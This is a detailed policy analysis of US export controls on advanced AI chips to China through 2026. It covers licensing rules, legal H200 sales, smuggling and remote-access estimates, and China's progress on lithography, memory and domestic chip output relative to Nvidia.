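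| Rule | Main test | Nvidia chip for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800, with links of 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; grey zone below | H20, with a TPP of 2,368 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 as well | None until the summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 |

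The revisions also covered more buyers and goods. From 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell controlled chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, and to anyone in 43 countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms need to make their own AI chips. In January 2025 it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences worldwide, with easier terms for trusted countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule.

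### The rules at the end of 2026

The current rule for China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse a licence for any advanced chip. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip is no better than an H200 or its equivalents. AMD's MI325X, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, falls just inside the limit. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which the United States had withheld from China since 2022, and has more memory.

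The exporter must certify that it will send no more than half as many of the chips to China and Macau as it has shipped to American customers, and that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other restricted countries. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubt that American officials can check much of this once the chips arrive, noting that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who owns them.

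BIS released its rule on Southeast Asia and remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

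The government had considered a narrower version much earlier. *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, a July 2025 Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post, describes a draft that covered only Malaysia and Thailand, at a time when chip shipments to Malaysia were surging. For the next 16 months, a buyer in Malaysia without a Chinese parent generally needed no licence. Chinese-owned buyers still needed one, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains in its account of guidance from June 2026. A smuggler could therefore get round the rule simply by setting up a company that did not look Chinese.

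### Legal sales

SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China within about a year. A million H20s have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 150,000 H100s. They were more useful than that for inference but less useful for training, because a developer would need to link over six times as many chips to get the same speed.

The H200 could have made legal sales far larger. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make in 2026. By the autumn the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers. Each buyer's allowance is probably up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), which would also total about a million.

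Few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US licensed for sale to China arrived. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, called deliveries negligible in July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, and Beijing decides case by case what may enter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a later Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Hong Kong may have been the only place that suited both governments, because it lies outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China. BIS, the US export control agency, still refuses by default sales to Chinese companies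 in third countries.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If an H200 costs $25,000 to $35,000, that is about 70,000 to 100,000 chips. The report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales. In November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not say why or for how long.

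The limit on legal sales in 2026 therefore came mostly from Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips. On paper, the United States had offered China several times as much computing speed as the H20 ever supplied.

### Diversion

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 were H100s or similar, they added about as much computing speed as a million legal H20s. The range is wide because nobody can sample smuggled goods, so researchers rely on court cases, resellers' advertisements and traders' accounts, each of which may show only a small part of the trade or count the same chips twice.

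Later reports mostly give the chips' dollar value rather than their number. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. At roughly $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 29,000 chips, nearly three times the CNAS minimum for all of 2024. The low end of the CNAS range therefore looks implausible for 2025.

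If the charges are true, prosecutions give a lower limit on smuggling that does not depend on estimates. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people in a case that involved 400 A100s. A month later the Justice Department announced a case involving $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or around 4,600 chips. The charges of March 2026 concern an alleged scheme worth billions of dollars. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the true destination of AI servers. Cases of this size show that smuggling goes beyond individuals carrying chips in their luggage, but they are a poor guide to the total, because prosecutors find only some smugglers and take years to charge them.

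The largest unresolved allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At $35,000 each, that would be about 137,000 chips, nearly as many as CNAS's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024. American officials suspect that some went to China illegally. Megaspeed denies this, and nobody has publicly shown how many, if any, left its data centres.

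The US government was divided over Megaspeed. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that four agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which decides, did not, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel had already put Megaspeed on an internal list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. Even if the allegation proves false, Megaspeed also rented computing power to others, and renting can let Chinese customers use chips in Malaysia without anyone smuggling them.

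Nvidia no longer says there is no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it." He blamed companies several steps down the supply chain and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any hardware, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Huang gave no figure, so he conceded that smuggling happens but not that it is large. CSET likewise calls diversion "indisputable" and its exact volume unknown. The charges of March 2026 and the CNAS median are both inconsistent with the view that diversion is negligible.

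### Remote access

A Chinese company can also rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that data centres could therefore serve customers to whom it would have been illegal to sell the same chips.

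Remote access has become a large part of China's supply. The Institute for Progress estimates that it could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 700,000, five times the CNAS median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024. Both the quarter and the 2.8 million are uncertain, and the estimates may define capacity differently.

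| Channel | Estimate | Approximate H100-equivalents | Who holds the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales, from mid-2024 | More than a million chips | 150,000 | Chinese buyers |
| Legal H200 sales, 2026 | Just under a million allowed; $2.4 billion sold in one quarter | 70,000 to 100,000 sold in that quarter | Chinese buyers, with many chips possibly in Hong Kong |
| Diversion, 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 | Chinese buyers |
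| Remote access, end of 2026 | A quarter of China's AI compute | 700,000 | Data-centre operators abroad |

The sales and diversion figures cover additions over a period, while the remote access figure is a total at one date, so the rows should not be added up.

The November 2026 rule is the first to cover remote access. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days at 35 per cent of their rated speed, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold for systemic risk. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take them nearly five months.

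The limit is low enough to matter, but customers can try to stay under it. The rule counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as a single system. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, each would be under the limit, and together they could carry out about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The developer would have to use the low-communication training methods that Kryś and colleagues describe, and BIS might treat the sites as linked if it found out. Tang and Tran report that members of their working group thought a regulator might have to set a threshold ten times lower to catch a job split ten ways. A lower threshold would mean closer monitoring of universities and small companies that do nothing wrong.

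An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose videos or products for users, is also hard to apply. These systems run on the same chips as language models, and some of the largest belong to Chinese companies. An operator has to know what its customer is computing to tell whether the exemption covers it. Classifiers can distinguish training from inference under test conditions, but researchers have mostly not tested them on telling a recommender system from a chatbot.

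BIS's legal authority is also uncertain. WilmerHale argues in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule appears to regulate a service as well as an export, although BIS had earlier supported new legislation, apparently because it believed it lacked this power. That legislation, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend American export controls to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, according to The Standard. Nvidia had lobbied against restricting remote access, but on 30 November it said it would support legislation to give the new rules a clear legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

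If the rule survives, it should be easier to enforce against rented chips than a sales ban is against smuggled ones, because the operator keeps the hardware and can end the service at once, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips can use them for years. But Tang and Tran warn that companies that lose their rented capacity might turn to smugglers. Chinese AI companies were also trying to reserve overseas capacity before the rule appeared, according to Reuters, as cited by The Tech Portal. It is too early to say how much rented capacity the rule has removed, because operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

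### Why chips already sold are harder to track

A government that wants to track new chips can start at the factory. Barnett points out that a few plants make nearly all high-end AI chips. Officials could record every chip's serial number and first buyer by dealing with very few companies, all of which have a commercial reason to cooperate.

A chip may go from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, a cloud company and eventually a second-hand dealer, and no single party has to know where it ends up. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. Barnett notes that they may have no formal records at all, so investigators can't find them through the financial and supply-chain data they usually follow.

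Missed chips also accumulate. If officials miss 1 per cent of new chips one year, they can improve their methods and miss fewer the next, but the chips they already missed stay missing. Barnett considers it difficult to regain control of existing hardware once it is lost, and recovering chips from hidden facilities would take great political effort. He thinks tracking new production is "considerably easier".

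The November rule tries to regulate some chips that have already been sold. If a foreign data centre starts to provide restricted customers with more than the permitted amount of computing power, its operator needs authorisation even if it bought the chips years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must also obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and must treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. For operators who were already serving Chinese companies, the stated penalty for not obtaining a licence is "future export restrictions". Like Nvidia's power to refuse further sales, this does little to deter a shell company that does not plan to buy again.

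Chips have therefore been excludable only under some conditions. The United States can keep a chip from a Chinese company while the manufacturer still has it, or while it belongs to an operator who wants to keep buying chips. In 2024 the controls failed for perhaps 140,000 chips that had passed to owners who did not fear losing future supplies. The controls never covered the chips that the rules allowed Nvidia to sell or, before November 2026, most of those that Chinese companies rented.

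### How much compute China has

Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The dataset is far from complete, and Chinese owners have had good reason to publish less since 2022. ChinaTalk's rough figure gives China a similar share, about 14 per cent of the leading AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, if the average chip is as fast as an H100. If the average chip is faster, China's true share would be lower.

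A small share could also reflect how much Chinese companies want to spend, so it does not prove that the controls worked. Their own statements are better evidence that they wanted more computing power than they could get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 per cent.

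Executives may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, such as winning subsidies or excusing a weaker product, and a company that uses smuggled chips will not mention them. But DeepSeek's explanation is specific and unflattering, and the three statements agree. By 2026, however, Beijing was causing part of the shortage. If Reuters is right about the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese regulators were holding back compute equal to more than a fifth of the total ChinaTalk counted.

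Despite the controls, China has enough chips for very large training runs. ChinaTalk's estimated total is about 75 times the 37,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. Even a tenth of that total would be enough for seven such runs at once, although the chips belong to many companies and some are poorly suited to training. A shortage of this kind still allows a single large run, but it limits how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve.

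### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers often measure the gap between two groups of models by how many months ago the leading group reached the other's current level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap on cyberattack tasks at 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI puts open-weight models about 4 months behind the overall frontier on its combined capability scale. Because Chinese developers make most of the strongest open-weight models, people often use Epoch AI's figure as a rough measure of how far behind China is.

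AISI's estimate covers one kind of ability, which matters to security officials but may not represent the rest. Success on test tasks also does not show how well a model would do against a defended network. Epoch AI's measure excludes closed Chinese models and includes open models from other countries. Tuning models to well-known benchmarks would make the gap look smaller than it is. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the gap between their unreleased models is larger than the gap between their released ones. None of these figures measures how many copies of a model each country can run, which a chip shortage should affect most.

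Chinese developers' lag of 4 to 7 months is surprisingly small given China's share of compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 3-fold a year, a developer who matches the leader 4 months later still needs 69 per cent of the leader's compute, and one who does so 7 months later needs 53 per cent. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China has about a fifth as much compute as the United States. One explanation is that a final training run uses only part of a company's compute, so a Chinese developer can do one large run by doing fewer experiments. Developers can also train on the outputs of American models, and MIRI estimates that efficiency may improve much faster than 3-fold a year for those catching up.

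Chinese developers may also have used chips that the controls were meant to keep from them. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue said in a November 2026 social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow exporters to sell to China. The post does not establish whether the companies rented the chips legally or obtained them from smugglers. If DePue is right, the 4-month gap partly reflects what Chinese developers can do with restricted American chips, and nobody has measured how far behind they would be without them.

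## Can China replace the foreign links in the chip supply chain?

Export controls on chips work only while the target country cannot make good chips itself. Chinese companies that lose access to Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei and several smaller Chinese designers. Those designers need Chinese factories, and the factories need machines that mostly come from abroad. The claim that a concentrated supply chain gives lasting leverage depends largely on whether China can replace those machines.

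### The argument of April 2020

Khan and Flynn reached their forecast, that China would find advanced chipmaking "nearly impossible" without foreign equipment, in four steps:

1. Advanced factories cannot run without specialised equipment, which makes up as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building one. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 per cent of the equipment market. Only two firms, ASML and Japan's Nikon, sold the lithography machines needed to mass-produce chips at 90 nanometres (nm) and below.
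2. China could not soon copy this equipment. Its firms made about 2 per cent of the world's supply and only a few of the dozens of types a factory needs. Khan and Flynn expected wasteful central planning, a shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines and the leaders' head start to keep it that way.
3. Machines already in China would gradually wear out, because Chinese chipmakers could not maintain them for long without the suppliers' help.
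4. If all three countries refused to sell and service the equipment, China's factories at 45 nm and below would therefore face closure. China's share of world capacity, weighted by the number of transistors produced, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

They also forecast that if China could buy everything except EUV machines, its factories might reach 7 nm but would get no further for the foreseeable future.

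The evidence for the third step was thin. Khan and Flynn cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that halted production after American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff in 2018. But the company was still setting up its machines, so its failure is weak evidence about factories that have run such machines for years.

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) made a different forecast the same year in CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*. He wrote of China's effort to build a chip industry that the United States "can slow this, but it cannot stop it". Beijing had pursued that goal for more than 30 years and had a strong technical workforce. Lewis also recalled that after the United States banned exports of satellite components to China, foreign companies designed the American parts out of their products.

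Lewis agreed that equipment was a chokepoint, so the two forecasts differ mainly on how long it would remain one. Khan and Flynn expected the barrier to hold for "the foreseeable future", and Lewis expected China to succeed "eventually". Neither gave a date, so events since 2020 cannot prove either forecast wrong. Lewis made a more specific prediction about Huawei. He warned that if the United States blocked chip sales, Huawei would design replacements and look to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, which is what happened.

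### How much equipment the three countries withheld

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Shortly before Khan and Flynn wrote, the Dutch government decided not to renew the company's licence to ship one there.

Older machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most precise of them, called immersion machines, shine it through a thin layer of water. Khan and Flynn wanted the three countries to stop selling these too, and pointed out that the wording of existing controls did not cover the more advanced immersion machines. The United States restricted its own advanced equipment in October 2022, and Japan followed in July 2023. The Dutch government closed the loophole in September 2023, more than three years after Khan and Flynn pointed it out, by requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines. It added two older models a year later.

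ASML kept selling its other machines to China. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, and more than 300 ASML systems operate there. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026.

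| Equipment or service | Withheld from China? | Since |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes | Before April 2020 |
| Better immersion DUV machines | Mostly, through Dutch licensing | September 2023, extended in September 2024 |
| Other DUV machines | No | – |
| ASML's servicing of DUV machines | Mostly not | – |

New sales bans would have less effect now than in 2020. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would have more effect, since without servicing, yields (the share of chips that work) at Chinese factories would reportedly fall within 12 to 18 months. That supports Khan and Flynn's third step, but it is a prediction. American firms have needed licences to support China's most advanced factories since October 2022, and those factories are still running, with ASML's continued help. The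 MATCH Act, an American bill introduced in April 2026, would ban both sales and servicing.

The "nearly impossible" forecast is untested because the three countries never jointly refused to sell and service the equipment. The Netherlands did withhold EUV machines, so the narrower forecast about them can be tested.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask to print a pattern on a silicon wafer. The closest spacing it can print in a single exposure depends on the wavelength of the light:

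finest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's process but cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and has an aperture of 1.35, so its half-pitch limit is about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine uses a wavelength of 13.5 nm and has an aperture of 0.33, so its limit is about 10 nm. "7 nanometres" is the name of a generation of chips, whose finest features have a half-pitch of roughly 15 to 20 nm.

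A factory with immersion machines can make finer patterns by printing in stages. It can divide one dense pattern into several sparser ones, then print and etch them in turn so that the lines interleave. It can also coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, leaving two lines in its place. Doing this twice cuts the 36 nm limit to about 9 nm. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, and Khan and Flynn assumed that immersion machines could reach that level.

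Each extra stage reduces a factory's capacity because the wafer goes through the machines again. A layer that needs four exposures instead of one takes four times as much lithography time. The patterns must also line up to within a few nanometres, and each extra stage adds to the risk of ruining the chip.

Defects do the most damage to large chips. If they fall at random, with D defects per square millimetre, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) of area A that escape them is:

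yield = e^(−D × A)

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, does not publish yields for its advanced processes. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI uses an example in which a Huawei phone chip has a 70 per cent yield. The table extends that example to other chip sizes.

| Die | Area | Yield at this defect rate | Yield if defects double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) | 49% |
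| One of two in the Ascend 950 AI chip | About 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| One of two in the older Ascend 910C | About 665 mm² | 18% | 3% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% | 2% |

Real yields for AI chips may be higher, because designers can include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But the table shows why a process that works well enough for phones can be very expensive for AI chips. In 2026, Huawei gave its new Ascend 950 much smaller dies than the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably to improve yields at SMIC.

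SMIC has mastered the technique. In April 2020 it could make only small numbers of 14 nm chips. In August 2023 Huawei began selling phones with a 7 nm chip from SMIC, and Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin chips (Global Times, *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*). SMIC's latest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest chips, fits 224 million. A teardown of a phone chip made on N+3 found progress in density but a significant efficiency gap with foreign competitors (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

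The forecast that China would stop at about 7 nm without EUV has largely held so far. SMIC's N+3 process fits roughly 91 million transistors per square millimetre, somewhat more than TSMC's first 7 nm process, so SMIC has gone slightly past the limit that Khan and Flynn named. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser, and SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

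SMIC can also make these chips in quantity. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. If 35 per cent of them work and each chip needs two, one wafer yields about 25 chips, so 1.5 million chips would take around 60,000 wafers, or one month of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. Phone chips and other customers use much of that capacity, and packaging losses would increase the number of wafers needed. Even so, SMIC's output is unlikely to limit Huawei, even with poor yields. SemiAnalysis likewise predicted that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

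Huawei's Ascend chips are slow to produce, however. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished processor, compared with three months for chips made with similar TSMC processes.

### Building lithography machines in China

If the Netherlands and Japan stopped selling older machines, China would need its own. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing immersion machines of its own design for limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. At that rate, China would take about 60 years to match the 300 or so ASML systems already in the country.

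Chinese firms are much stronger in the equipment that etches patterns into a wafer and deposits new layers on it, according to James. That strength helps them print patterns in stages, which takes more etching and deposition as well as more exposures. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a state-backed toolmaker, claims that its dry DUV machines, which print more coarsely than immersion machines, have processed over 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Khan and Flynn's view that China could not soon replace imported equipment has held for lithography but looks weaker for other steps.

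China has a prototype EUV machine that generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Korea Herald, relayed in the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*). Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed the machine early that year at a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Beijing's target for a working chip is 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic.

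In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed a separate EUV light source, with about 90 per cent of its components made in China. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that nobody outside the company has seen it working. The company also seems to measure the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures it after the collecting mirrors have absorbed a share.

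ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long China might need to reach high-volume production with its own EUV machines. ASML's early machines had light sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, and chipmakers began high-volume production with EUV only in 2019. At the same speed, a Chinese project at a similar stage in 2026 would reach volume production around 2033. It might go faster, since its engineers know which approach works and some of them helped to build the original. It might also go slower, because ASML could buy lasers and mirrors from the best suppliers in the world. The mirrors must be extremely precise, and lenses can't replace them because most materials absorb EUV light.

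Experts quoted in The Tribune doubt that China will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

### Memory, packaging and design software

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a processor. HBM is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of fine wires. Khan and Flynn's argument about chip factories did not single out HBM, which has become the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip.

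Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. After allowing for yields, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will have 11 times as much by 2028.

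Huawei has designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making two versions of its Ascend 950 chip. One processes users' prompts and uses slower memory, which carries 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei reserves HBM, which carries 4 terabytes per second, for the version that generates the answers.

China is relatively strong in packaging, the step that joins processor and memory dies into one chip. Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to gain density by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says its 2026 phone chip, the first to use the method, has 53.5 per cent more transistors in the same area. Large AI chips are much harder to stack. At the defect rate in the table above, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would have no defects, compared with only 1 or 2 per cent of two-layer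 stacks of 800 mm² dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack dies made on a far denser process.

China depends on foreign machines even for bonding dies together, and Epoch AI found that most of this equipment falls outside American export controls. The main suppliers are the Dutch company Besi and the Austrian company EV Group. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Khan and Flynn acknowledged in a note that controlling some kinds of equipment would require more countries to join, and named Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among others, but not Austria.

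There is less evidence about design software, the programs engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens' American software business dominate the market. In late May 2025 the US government required them to obtain licences to sell to China, but it lifted the requirement in early July, too soon to show how well Chinese designers could manage without their software. Epoch AI lists better design software among the advances that Huawei still needs to meet its stacking targets for 2031.

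### Chinese output in Nvidia's units

Counting chips exaggerates Chinese output because each Chinese chip has less computing power. Epoch AI measures production in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip of 2026, counts as about half an H100. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

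Other Chinese firms also make AI chips. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI chips delivered in China in 2025, about 812,000 of them Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. But many of the other firms' chips are less powerful, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80 per cent of China's AI computing power. On that assumption, all Chinese firms together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, just under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei's share of computing power were only half, like its share of chips, the total would be nearly 8 per cent of Nvidia's output.

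Chinese factories did not make everything in those chips. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. It estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The other 990,000 are Ascend 950s, which probably use Chinese memory. These Ascend 950s provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

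McGuire's estimates, made a year earlier, help to show how far the answer depends on assumptions.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's AI chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | – | About 1% |

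McGuire called the high case very aggressive, but Huawei's output in 2025 matched it. His middle case had assumed 400,000 chips, and the US Commerce Department had said that all of China would make only 200,000. American forecasts were too low partly because forecasters did not foresee how long Huawei's stock of foreign parts would last. McGuire was arguing for keeping the controls, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. His conclusion about share still holds, even though he underestimated the number of chips, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

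H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and leave out memory, networks and software. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's, compared with 1 per cent when measured by arithmetic. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with Nvidia's 72, and plans systems of 8,192. Its software is much weaker. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

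### Three meanings of durable leverage

People who disagree about whether the supply chain gives lasting leverage are often asking different questions. Some ask whether China can make an advanced AI chip at all, others whether it can make enough of them, and others whether it can make one as good as the best foreign chip.

| What China might lack | Position in 2026 | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Any advanced AI chip of its own | Makes 7 nm processors at SMIC and some HBM at CXMT, mostly on foreign equipment | The gap has closed, unless the three countries also withdraw older machines and servicing |
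| Volume | About 5% of Nvidia's computing power, some of it with foreign parts | Huawei's share is likely to fall until 2028, though output grows in absolute terms |
| A frontier chip | Huawei's best chip is three to four years behind Nvidia's | Epoch AI expects the same lag until at least 2030 |

The supply chain still provides leverage over how many chips China can make and how advanced they are, in large part because export controls cover both EUV machines and HBM. But this leverage only limits how much computing power China can add each year. On paper, Chinese output in 2026 alone would be enough for about 30 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. A government can therefore still use the supply chain to preserve its lead over China, but not to keep China below a fixed compute threshold.

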